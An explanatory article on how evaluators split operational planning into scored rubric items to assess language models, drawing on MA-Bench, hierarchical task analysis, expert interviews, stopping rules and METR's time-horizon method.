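# Splitting complex planning tasks into measured subtasks to evaluate language models

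## What operational planning is and why evaluators split it

Operational planning is the work of turning direction from a higher authority, along with many reports, orders and constraints, into a plan that an organisation can carry out. Two competent staffs can read the same documents and write different plans that are both right. This makes planning hard to assess in a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI model can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it tends to do in use. Evaluators therefore usually split the work into separately scored subtasks and infer the model's planning ability from the scores. This inference is the weak point, because a model may earn most of its marks on subtasks that require only careful reading, and readers may then credit it with judgement that the test hardly measured.

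### What a planning staff produces

In the US armed forces, planning that involves more than one service follows the seven-step Joint Planning Process, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in the manual Joint Publication 5-0. An order or warning from a higher authority starts the planning. The commander's staff then analyses the mission, develops several possible courses of action, wargames them and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes it up as a plan or order.

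*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) describes mission analysis as the first of these steps in which the staff produces its own judgements. The staff reads the whole situation and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Every later step depends on the result. If the staff overlooks a prohibition during mission analysis, all the courses of action it later compares may violate that prohibition.

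Gulf Guardian, one of the fictional crises in MA-Bench, illustrates the work. After killings of civilians in Cuba, the US president asks the United Nations Security Council to authorise a protective force, and Russia and China veto the resolution. The president then declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast without a UN mandate and warns that the United States will meet further killings with force. He also directs the military to plan operations ashore and regime change, but nobody may carry out these plans without a decision by the National Command Authority, the top civilian leadership. According to the scenario's documents, this planning must stay separate from the protective operation in fact and in appearance, because mixing the two would support the charge that the United States is preparing an invasion. The staff has to extract several products from material like this.

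| Product | What the staff must state | Example from Gulf Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Specified tasks, which an order names; implied tasks, which no order names but the mission needs; essential tasks, without which the mission fails | Specified: prepare plans for operations ashore. Implied: settle terms with partner governments |
| Constraints and restraints | Actions the force must take, and actions it must not take | Do not merge regime-change planning with civilian protection |
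| Facts and assumptions | What the staff can rely on, and what it must suppose for now in order to keep planning | Fact: the Bahamas is willing to receive Cubans. Assumption: partners will share the burden once they agree terms |
| Information requirements | What the commander still needs to know, each item tied to a decision | Will the *Nimitz* carrier strike group be available when the commander makes a recommendation to the National Command Authority? |
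| Risks | Dangers to the mission and to the force, with ways to reduce them | Havana, Moscow and Beijing persuade others that the operation is an invasion |

Out of all this the staff writes a restated mission, a single sentence that gives who, what, when, where and why.

### Planning tests that a program can mark

Earlier tests of planning in language models used tasks whose end state a program can check. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, took theirs from classical planning, a branch of AI that describes a problem by a start state $I$, a goal $G$ and a set of permitted actions. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$. The checking program begins at $s_0 = I$ and walks through the plan one action at a time. It allows action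 $a_t$ only if $\text{pre}(a_t) \subseteq s_{t-1}$, and then computes

$$s_t = (s_{t-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_t)) \cup \text{add}(a_t).$$

A plan of $n$ actions is valid if the program allowed every action and $G \subseteq s_n$.

Such a test needs no reference plan either, because any valid plan counts unless the question asks for an optimal one. In one PlanBench example, the goal was to put an orange block on a red one. The stored solution had four steps. GPT-4's plan had six because it first moved the red block unnecessarily, but the program still accepted it. The test does need a complete description of the world that gives "valid" an exact meaning.

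The early evidence that language models cannot plan is out of date. For some years, researchers cited results such as GPT-4 solving about a third of the block-stacking problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 new and much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks where PlanBench had at most five. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string.

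TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, applied the same idea to everyday travel. A model searches six travel databases and returns an itinerary of several days, and scripts check it against common sense and the traveller's stated limits on budget, lodging, food and transport. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses this scoring protocol and explains how the scores are calculated. The micro pass rate is the share of all constraints that the plans satisfy. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint of a given kind. If two itineraries are each checked against ten constraints of one kind, and one itinerary breaks a single constraint, the micro rate is 19/20, or 95%, and the macro rate is 50%. The final pass rate counts only plans that the model delivers and that satisfy every constraint of every kind. This is an end-to-end success rate, the share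 of unaided attempts in which a model completes the whole task.

Those figures can differ widely. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) lists a simple agent built on a small Gemini model that satisfied about four in five constraints but had a final pass rate of 7.2%. The paper's own method reached 65.6% with the older GPT-4o. *TriFlow* (2025), also using GPT-4o, reached 91.1% on the benchmark's 180 validation tasks by sending each plan through up to eight rounds of correction. The first agents, in 2024, reached 0.6%. Much of this gain comes from elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools and computing time to get a model's best performance. In Jeong and colleagues' system, software removed options that broke a constraint before the model chose among the rest, so the 65.6% measures the model and the software together.

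Newer tests of this type remain hard. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on travel tasks over a synthetic database. The best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. Nearly all of its difficulty came from needs the traveller had not stated. It met those on 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, compared with at least 86.7% for every other requirement. A program can still score these needs, because the researchers gave each type of traveller a complete, fixed list of required facilities. The list is not stated to the model, but the program checks the hotel's record for each item.

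### Why a brief resists this kind of marking

Nobody can write such a list of facilities for Gulf Guardian without first doing the mission analysis. The model writes a brief, the planning document that the evaluator grades, and it has no end state for a program to test. Comparing the brief with a reference answer works no better, because two sound briefs may differ in wording, order and emphasis. A similarity score would give a good brief a low score for differing from the reference and could give a poor one a high score for similar wording.

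Models' omissions cause more trouble than their errors. One of the Gulf Guardian documents has a table listing seven governments that have offered help and what each would do. A brief by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cites the paragraph with this table three times but names none of the governments, referring only to "willing regional partners". A reader who only checked the citations would pass the brief, but a staff working from it would not know which embassies to call. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count six in ten of the requirements that models fail as outright omissions.

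A brief can also go wrong by overstating certainty. In another scenario, Jagged Anvil, an intelligence summary attributes hostile acts to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence. A brief that presents the attribution as established changes the problem the commander thinks he is solving, yet the overstatement may well make the brief read better.

The solution is to fix in advance what a sound brief has to determine. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' notation, the source documents form a packet $X = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$, the model $A$ turns it into a brief $y = A(X)$, and experts write a set of requirements $R = \{r_1, \dots, r_m\}$. The evaluator then checks whether $y$ satisfies each $r_i$, ignoring style and layout. This replaces one question that nobody can mark with many yes-or-no questions that a grader can answer. The score therefore depends on how complete $R$ is, because even a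 good judgement earns no credit if the experts forgot to list it.

### Two ways to split a task

Evaluators can divide planning either into requirements for the finished document or into milestones, which mark successive points in the work. For the Joint Planning Process, the milestones might be a completed mission analysis, then a course of action that respects the restraints, then a reasoned choice between alternatives. Milestones show how far an attempt got and where it stopped.

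In a small travel-planning example from Jeong and colleagues, an agent writes down a condition that its next action should bring about, acts, and then checks whether the condition holds. Runs that failed overall had still confirmed 44% of their planned conditions on average, and the failures clustered on choosing a hotel and arranging the return journey. A pass-or-fail score would have hidden both facts. Some caution is needed with these percentages because the agent set its own conditions and a language model checked them. On one set of multi-step questions, the checker's judgment that the goal had been reached agreed with the correct answer only 60% of the time. An evaluator comparing models would have to set the conditions beforehand, but a model could then reach a good plan by another route and miss them.

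Rubric items divide the finished brief rather than the process of writing it. Each item is a single pass/fail requirement, written by an expert, that the grader checks the brief against. Together, the items show what the brief contains and what it lacks. The same list applies whether a model writes the brief in one go or a system drafts it for hours, so the items cannot show where in the process a missing judgement was lost.

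MA-Bench reports scores for twelve "steps", from higher mission and intent through to military objectives. These steps are headings in a single document, and each rubric item belongs to one of them. A low score under "decision points" means that the brief lacks content of that kind, not that the model completed eight steps and failed at the ninth.

### MA-Bench in outline

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues at Scale AI and Data Machines released the benchmark in October 2026. Its ten scenarios are synthetic but use real geography and real states. Each scenario has a packet of ten to twelve documents in the format a staff would receive, such as intelligence summaries, orders of battle, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. Packets range from about 36,000 to 243,000 characters. They are deliberately incomplete. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures differ between sources, and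 a brief can earn marks for pointing this out. Gulf Guardian's packet has 12 documents totaling about 80,000 characters.

Planning experts wrote 1,257 rubric items for the ten scenarios, including 165 for Gulf Guardian. Across all the scenarios, 1,100 items describe something that a good brief contains. The other 157 are negative items. Each describes a specific mistake, such as the overconfident attribution in Jagged Anvil, and a brief that makes the mistake loses marks. Every item also has a grounding tier, which shows where its answer comes from. For Tier 1 items (400), one document states the answer outright. For Tier 2 items (406), the planner must assemble the answer from several facts. For Tier 3 items (451), the answer appears nowhere and the planner must infer it. The Gulf Guardian rubric has a Tier 1 item on whether the brief reports the no-fly zone, and a Tier 3 item on whether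 it brings out the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change later. The Tier 3 item is an example of a judgement-heavy step, a subtask whose answer the planner must infer and on which competent experts may disagree.

Twenty models wrote briefs of at most 3,000 words from the same instructions. A judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, scored the briefs against the rubric without seeing the packets. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of four trained military planners and reported kappa, which measures agreement between graders beyond what chance would produce. None of the planners wrote a brief, so the benchmark lacks a human baseline, the score of people who did the same task under comparable conditions.

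Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the formal problems than the best specialised planner, but ranked seventeenth of the twenty models on MA-Bench. One model is weak evidence, and many of the models ranked above it are newer. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that skill at reaching a defined goal carries over to working out what the problem is.

### Who uses the results

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, described the most consequential use of such tests in a 2025 call for proposals. Under "if-then commitments", AI developers promise to take a particular step, such as pausing training or tightening security, if a model crosses a capability threshold. Governments and regulators rely on the same measurements, but the funder doubted that the methods were mature enough for this use. One of its criteria for new tests was construct validity, meaning that a high score should go with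 high performance in the real task and a low score with low performance. It said that separate subtasks help to tell weak models apart, but that a high score should require a model to find the necessary subtasks itself, work out how they relate and chain them together unsupervised. By that standard, MA-Bench gives the model some help because its instructions name all twelve headings, though the model still has to work out what belongs under each.

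Agencies that buy AI systems have a more practical interest. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, urges them to require repeated evaluations and to ask what a model adds to the means a particular user already has. A militia without trained planners might gain a good deal from a mediocre brief that would add little for an army that has them.

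Users also differ in which evaluation error matters most to them. A regulator watching for a dangerous capability is most concerned about a test that underrates the model, for instance because the evaluators put little effort into elicitation. For a headquarters that wants to let a model draft its mission analysis, the greater risk is overrating the model, and the total score matters less than which parts of the brief an officer has to redo by hand.

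## Drawing up the list of subtasks with experts

An evaluator first writes down the claim that the scores should support, because it determines which subtasks belong on the list. If a headquarters wants a model to draft its mission analysis, the list has to cover the whole brief, including the routine parts, because an officer must supply whatever the model leaves out. If a regulator wants to know what a model adds to manuals and search engines, the evaluator can drop the steps that anyone can look up.

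The evaluator then gathers doctrine and experts, drafts the upper levels of the list, has the experts challenge the draft and add tasks, and removes duplicates. The evaluator stops splitting tasks at a point they can justify. Much of this procedure comes from ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines and systems.

### Splitting by goals

The best-known method of this kind is hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller goals, then breaks those down further. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett (2003) describes how he and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. In *Hierarchical task analysis*, Stanton (2006) reviews later uses, including interface design and error prediction.

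Annett starts from what the work must achieve, rather than from a list of what workers do, as earlier analysts had, because people reach the same goal in complex tasks by different routes. For every goal, the analyst asks the people who run or use the system what objective evidence would show success and what would follow from failure. If they have no answer, Annett concludes that they are unclear about what the system is for, and he doubts the whole analysis. A reader can check "State every restraint that the orders place on the force" by comparing the brief with the orders, but "Produce a good mission analysis" is too vague to check.

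The basic unit of the analysis is an operation, which consists of a goal, the circumstances that make the goal active, the action that serves it, and the feedback that shows success. In this method, a plan is the rule for the order in which people carry out the smaller operations. It may set a fixed sequence, make the next operation depend on a condition, or have people do several at once.

Annett gives the example of an anti-submarine team in a warship's operations room, whose goal is to escort a valuable ship, such as a troopship, to a rendezvous. The team must identify threats and respond to them. It identifies threats by scanning for contacts and classifying them, and the plan is for the team to do both in parallel. To classify a contact, the team may check a chart to see whether the contact is a known rock, wreck or pipeline. For each operation, the analysts recorded how to measure success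 and what teamwork it required, and instructors later used a scoring system based on this analysis. An evaluator of language models similarly wants a list of subtasks with a way to measure success on each.

As a logical check, Annett also requires the operations under any goal to be mutually exclusive, so that none repeats another, and exhaustive, so that together they amount to the goal.

### A first draft and the experts who challenge it

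For mission analysis, joint doctrine supplies the upper levels of the list. Staffs must give the commander a list of tasks, a list of restraints and other products, and the twelve headings of MA-Bench follow these products. Other subjects have no such manual. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether AI models could help someone use bacteria as a weapon. As far as they know, nobody who builds such tests has planned or carried out an attack of this kind, so they had to rely on past cases and deduction.

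Ackerman and colleagues drafted a set of broad categories from the literature and their own experience, and showed it to ten biosecurity experts with technical and operational backgrounds. The experts looked mainly for parts that were missing or wrong. The resulting list had 9 categories, which the researchers divided into 27 elements. People in the field usually speak of a "biothreat chain", but the review showed that the process often loops back on itself and can follow several paths, so the researchers called their structure a schema instead.

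Starting from a draft saves the experts' time, but it can also narrow their view. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, cite research showing that people who receive a ready-made framework to help them recall the parts of a problem are poor judges of whether it is complete, and may think it more complete than it is. An evaluator can guard against this by asking two or three experts to write their own version of the upper levels before they see the draft. The ten experts in the biothreat project reviewed the schema and then wrote tasks for it, which Ackerman and colleagues count as validation, but people who had no part in the list would have tested it more rigorously.

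Choosing experts is also difficult. Organisations tend to measure expertise by rank or years of service, but Klein and MacGregor point out that neither tracks performance very well. The best people are often too busy for long interviews, and some dislike talking about how they work. Experts may also avoid contradicting one another for professional reasons, which is a good reason to interview them separately before they meet.

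### Recovering the decisions that experts leave out

Even willing experts leave out much of what they know when they describe their work, because long practice has made it automatic. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared what three surgeons said while teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway with a reference list of 46 steps. On average, they omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In a later interview, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after the interviewer's prompts. The sample is tiny and the list had only five decisions, but the results suggest that a planner who is emailed a request for a list of tasks will leave out a lot, most likely the judgements that the test is supposed to measure.

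Consulting several experts reduces omissions. If the surgeons' omissions were independent, three of them together would miss $0.56^3$, or 18%, of the steps without prompting and $0.34^3$, or 4%, with it. In practice they will miss more, because the same steps tend to become automatic for all of them.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering this kind of knowledge. Klein and MacGregor's report describes one of the main ones, the critical decision method, in which the interviewer asks about a real incident that was out of the ordinary. The useful incidents fall between the routine and the wholly unfamiliar, where a less experienced person might well have failed. Routine cases reveal little because the expert handles them without thinking, and wholly unfamiliar ones mostly reveal general reasoning because the expert is a novice at them.

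The interview has several stages:

1. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident, preferably from the last three months. Mistakes are also good material.
2. The expert tells the story from start to finish with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they draw up a timeline of events and the information available at each moment, often with a map.
4. The interviewer asks when the expert's understanding of the situation changed, and which cues changed it.
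5. The interviewer then goes through each decision point, meaning a moment at which the expert could have acted differently.

Suppose a planner describes an exercise in which the staff blamed an attack on the wrong militia. When asked what changed their mind, the planner remembers a second report that placed the militia's boats elsewhere. A manual would probably have yielded the task "assess who carried out the attack". The interview adds "state what new information would change that assessment". A brief on Jagged Anvil should include that judgement, because the attribution there is moderately confident.

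People remember vivid and recent events best, so a list made only from the incidents they recall in these interviews would contain many crises and too little of the dull work that matters. The evaluator still needs doctrine to cover that work.

### Adding tasks and removing duplicates

Ackerman and colleagues asked their ten experts to name the tasks under each element, beginning with the elements they knew best. The tasks had to be specific to biological weapons and likely to stay valid for at least five years. The experts labelled each task by necessity, context and type. For necessity, they marked whether the task was essential or only improved the chance of success. For context, they marked whether it always applied or depended on the agent, the attacker's objective or the chosen pathway. For type, they marked it as technical, operational or a mixture. After the researchers merged overlapping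 suggestions, 117 tasks remained.

The labels would be just as useful for military planning. A staff must always restate the mission, but it needs terms for receiving refugees only if the crisis produces refugees. Without a context label, an evaluator might carry the refugee item over from Gulf Guardian to a scenario that has no refugees.

Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that someone might ask while attempting each task. The researchers included novices because they ask different questions from experts. At least three people worked on every task, and five on those where the experts expected AI to help most. Together, the two groups wrote 2,991 questions, about 26 per task.

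The researchers kept 1,361 of the questions. They removed those that nobody could understand or that were easy to answer without AI, and merged those that differed only in wording. They also set aside questions about terrorism in general for use in other tests, and some that were so specific that they belonged to the later stage of writing prompts.

Some of the 1,630 removed questions were not duplicates, and whether some of them should be left out depends on the claim being tested. Ackerman and colleagues wanted to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives beyond existing sources of information, and easy questions are useless for that purpose. To test whether a model can do the whole job by itself, an evaluator has to put the easy steps back in, because a plan can fail on those too. The general operational questions also have to go back in. Ackerman and colleagues criticise earlier tests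 for neglecting operational work, and their schema includes operational tasks specific to biological weapons, but an evaluator who relied on this list alone would leave out general skills that the undertaking needs.

The researchers published the categories and elements but share the full task list only with vetted users, because an attacker could use it as a blueprint. The precaution is sensible, but it means few outsiders can look for gaps in the list. Evaluators of military planning may face the same trade-off.

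### Where to stop splitting

Any task can be split further, so the analyst needs a stopping rule. Annett and his colleague Duncan proposed one in 1967. For each operation, the analyst estimates the probability of failure, $p$, and the cost of failure, $c$, and stops splitting when the product is acceptably low:

$$p \times c \le k,$$

where $k$ is the expected loss that the people responsible are willing to accept.

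Take two tasks from Gulf Guardian, with invented numbers. The planners rate costs from 0 to 100 and accept an expected loss of 5. They think that a model has a 5% chance of failing to report the no-fly zone, at a cost of 60. The product is 3, and they leave this task whole. For keeping the planning for regime change apart from the protective operation, they put the chance of failure at 30% and the cost at 80, which gives 24. They therefore split it:

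| Part of the task | $p$ | $c$ | $p \times c$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the order permits only planning for now | 0.05 | 80 | 4 | Stop |
| Keep the two efforts apart in fact | 0.05 | 80 | 4 | Stop |
| Keep them apart in the eyes of other governments | 0.20 | 80 | 16 | Split further |

If only one part fails at a time, the three products add up to the original 24. The split shows where most of the danger comes from.

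The result is a list that goes deep in some places and stays shallow in others. Annett defends this unevenness with a piece of statistics. If the errors of a system's parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2.$$

If the errors in three parts have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 6, the total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{41}$, or about 6.4. Eliminating the smallest error reduces this only to 6.3, while halving the largest reduces it to 3.7. Detail is therefore most useful where the large failures are. Annett accordingly objects to using a fixed number of levels, a common practice in the military and other large organisations, because some parts of the work then get too much detail and others too little.

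In practice, analysts often don't follow the rule strictly. Annett reports a survey in which only half of 30 defence-industry task analyses stated any stopping rule. The estimates of $p$ and $c$ are often guesses. They also depend on who performs the task, so an analysis for training complete novices needs much more detail than one for studying experienced operators. For language models, the evaluator can estimate $p$ by having a few models of different strength write briefs before fixing the list. An estimate from only the strongest model will make the list too coarse to show where weaker ones fail.

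Splitting tasks for an evaluation has a side effect that Annett did not have to worry about: each new item adds to the total score, so the areas that experts split most finely count the most. Verdict counts published by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues imply that 182 of MA-Bench's 1,100 positive items concern the operational environment and the threat, while 29 concern decision points and the places that the staff should watch. In a plain count of items, describing the situation therefore counts about six times as much as foreseeing the decisions it will force. Perhaps there is more to say about the environment. Even so, readers need these counts before they can treat the total as a measure of judgement, and weighting items by importance only partly corrects the imbalance.

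Klein and MacGregor raise a more basic objection to fine splitting. They argue that expertise is hard to define as a sum of tiny skills, just as phonetic rules, syntax and vocabulary together do not explain fluency in a language. This seems right for steps that rely heavily on judgement. If experts split the weighing of two risks into "mentions risk A" and "mentions risk B", a model can pass both items without comparing the risks. It is better to stop splitting one level higher, as long as a grader can still answer yes or no.

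### Writing items that a grader can decide

Once the experts know what to test, they have to word the rubric items. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set six requirements for each item. The faulty examples below are invented.

| Requirement | Meaning | An item that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | It tests one claim or behaviour | "Reports the no-fly zone and the closure of the port" |
| Binary | The only answers are yes and no | "How well does the brief treat risk?" |
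| Observable | The answer shows in the brief, whatever the model intended or did on the way | "Did the model consider Havana's point of view?" |
| Grounded | It rests on doctrine or evidence, with a citation that others can follow | "Recommends a blockade", with no source |
| Self-contained | A grader can decide without opening the packet | "Names every partner in the table" |
| Non-duplicative | No other item tests the same thing | A second item on the no-fly zone in other words |

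They also ban vague tests of completeness, marks for good prose, and anything a model could satisfy by copying obvious text. The last ban is hard to apply because Tier 1 items test stated facts, and someone has to decide which of these are too obvious to include.

Their own short example of splitting is an instruction to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage", which becomes two items. A harder case is an item from Gulf Guardian. It asks whether the brief derives an information requirement on the readiness of the plans for operations ashore and regime change, and on the availability of the *Nimitz* carrier strike group, and ties this to the recommendation to the National Command Authority. A brief by Claude Opus 5 asked whether the *Nimitz* group would be available. It failed the item, because it mentioned neither the readiness of the plans nor the recommendation. Split up, the requirement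 might read:

- Does the brief ask whether the *Nimitz* carrier strike group will be available?
- Does the brief ask whether the plans for operations ashore and for regime change are ready?
- Does the brief explain that the commander needs to know about the *Nimitz* group or the readiness of these plans in order to make a recommendation to the National Command Authority?

Claude's brief would now pass one item of three, and a reader could see what was missing. The last question repeats the names so that a grader can answer it on its own. It is also the only question that tests the link between the information and the decision. Without it, the evaluation would no longer test judgement, only whether the brief mentions two things.

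Some of the published items still combine several requirements. One requires a brief to name seven partner governments and the UN refugee agency, so a brief that names six of the governments should fail just like one that names none. Splitting the item into eight would be fairer to the first brief but would give the partners eight times the weight in the total score, so experts could reasonably keep it whole. Another item is harder to defend. To pass, a brief must report both the no-fly zone and the president's warning that he will meet further killings with force, but the fail condition mentions only the zone, so a brief that reports the zone but not the warning meets neither condition.

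Trial grading reveals such faults. Between a trial with four planners and the final version, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues restored one item, reworded five, and corrected thirteen negative items worded with the wrong polarity. They then froze the list before the judge received any model's benchmark brief, so that nobody could adjust it to fit the results.

### Keeping the answers out of the packet

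Experts write better items if they can see what a finished mission analysis led to. For MA-Bench, they had documents that a staff produces after the analysis, such as orders to subordinate commands, the commander's critical information requirements, and charts of expected enemy activity. A model that saw these documents could copy answers from them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore withhold them from the model and record the reason for withholding each one in an index.

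To enforce this, they keep the visible documents in a separate set and build the packet and any search index only from that set. Each document has a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the text. Before grading starts, a program compares the hashes with the stored list and logs them so that every score can be traced to a known version of the packet.

Withholding the later orders also creates the risk that an expert who has read them will write an item that nobody could derive from the earlier documents. Such an item would reward lucky guesses. A second expert who has seen only the packet should therefore try to justify each item. Successful briefs provide further evidence that an item is achievable. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian failed to name the partner governments, but another named all seven.

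### Faults to look for in the finished list

Operational steps are easy to overlook because technical ones make better test questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing tasks that form steps on a path to harm, so that the results can help estimate success on the whole path. Every model tested beat the median human expert on all three of its biology tasks. But the paper acknowledges that these tasks do not cover every step, and the scores cannot show whether a model would get stuck on one of the others. In Gulf Guardian, a list drafted only from the orders would leave out implied tasks such as the negotiations with partner governments. A good way to find such gaps is to tell an experienced planner that every item on the list is done and ask what still prevents the force from acting.

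Overlapping items make a small improvement look large. The ban on mixing regime-change planning with the protective operation could appear under higher intent, restraints and risk. If experts write an item for each heading, a model may gain three marks for identifying the ban once. Ackerman and colleagues describe the same problem in large sets of unconnected questions, where the answers to 10 or 20 questions can depend on one underlying ability. If nearly every trial brief either passes both of two items or fails both, the experts should check whether the items test the same thing.

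A list can also require one method where several would work. Klein and MacGregor describe a rescue commander who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass. He rejected the usual harness, then a second piece of equipment, and settled on a ladder belt without ever comparing the options side by side. He would have failed an item that required a comparison of three options. In joint planning, such an item has a basis in doctrine, which directs staff to compare courses of action, but the experts should be able to cite that basis. MA-Bench is meant to ignore layout, but a keyword count of the judge's reasons attributed 2.5% of the failed positive items to content under the wrong heading, so the expected structure seems to have affected the grading a little.

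The last fault is a list that doesn't require a plan to connect its parts. The Claude Opus 5 brief that left out the partners listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence about the killings in another. Two separate items on these points would have given it full marks. MA-Bench has an item on how protecting civilians would weaken the source of the regime's strength, and the brief failed it because it never made that connection. Experts can find where such items are needed by asking what a commander would have to know from each pair of headings together.

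## Assigning a difficulty to each subtask

A plain count of passes treats every subtask as equally hard. Two models that each pass 80 of Gulf Guardian's 165 items may differ a great deal if one of them passed only the items that any careful reader would get. To tell such models apart, evaluators give each subtask a difficulty. They can base it on five kinds of evidence:

| Measure | How the evaluator gets it | What it assumes |
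|---|---|---|
| Time a skilled person needs | Time several people and average those who succeed | Whatever takes people longer is also harder for models |
| Share of people who succeed | Give the task to a group and count the successes | The group is the right one to compare with, and models fail where people do |
| Expert ratings | Ask experts how hard the task is, without having them do it | Experts can judge the difficulty of work that they do by habit |
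| Success rate of reference models | Run several models many times | Other models will find the same tasks hard |
| Kind of reasoning required | Label the answer as stated, assembled or inferred | Inferring is harder than assembling, and assembling is harder than finding |

The experts behind MA-Bench labelled each item by how much it matters to the analysis, not by how difficult it is. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' results, models passed 57% of the critically important items and 38% of those labelled "important", so treating the labels as difficulty ratings would put the two groups in the wrong order.

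### From human times to a time horizon

The best-known difficulty scale for AI tasks is based on how long the tasks take humans. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this scale to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which has five steps.

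1. The researchers collect tasks that a program can score, mostly in software. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds. One of the longest asks for a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies, and takes eight hours. METR (2026) enlarged the original set of 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.
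2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4}$, or two hours.
3. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every run counts as a pass or a fail.
4. The researchers fit a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is a task's human time, the probability of success is

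$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(\ln h - \ln t))}.$$

5. They choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that best fit the passes and fails, and read the horizons off the curve.

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $P$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For any other probability $p$, the horizon is $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$, which gives $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$ for 80%.

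Suppose a model has $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 1. Its chance of success is 50% on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task, so its 80% horizon is half an hour. The models in Kwa and colleagues' paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. By March 2026, METR had estimated it at just under 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She works at METR and does not take the exact number literally, because the task set had few very long tasks. For the same reason, METR warned on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

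METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main figures from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the 2025 paper.

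### What a time horizon does not mean

In a note that METR published in January 2026, one of the 2025 paper's main authors listed common misreadings. A five-hour horizon means that a model can replace five hours of human work half the time, not that it can work alone for five hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

A manager also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR has too few tasks to measure reliability that high. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

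Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A software horizon therefore can't be used as a planning horizon. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues estimate that a planning team needs a week or more to write a mission analysis brief, which is about the length of GPT-6 Astra's software horizon. If that horizon applied to planning, GPT-6 Astra would complete roughly half of the briefs. No model came near completing one, although GPT-6 Astra got 53% of MA-Bench's items right.

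The scale also depends on which people the researchers time. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same problems. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. An evaluator who times planners on Gulf Guardian would have to decide whether they should already know the Caribbean, because a planner who has worked on Cuba for years may recognise at once what a newcomer has to look up.

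### How errors in human times bias the result

The human times are rough. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimated its length, sometimes with an expert's help. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 29% of the 228 tasks as estimated this way. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four, so they are almost as accurate as one timed attempt. However, METR could check them only on tasks that someone had completed, and estimates for the rest may be worse.

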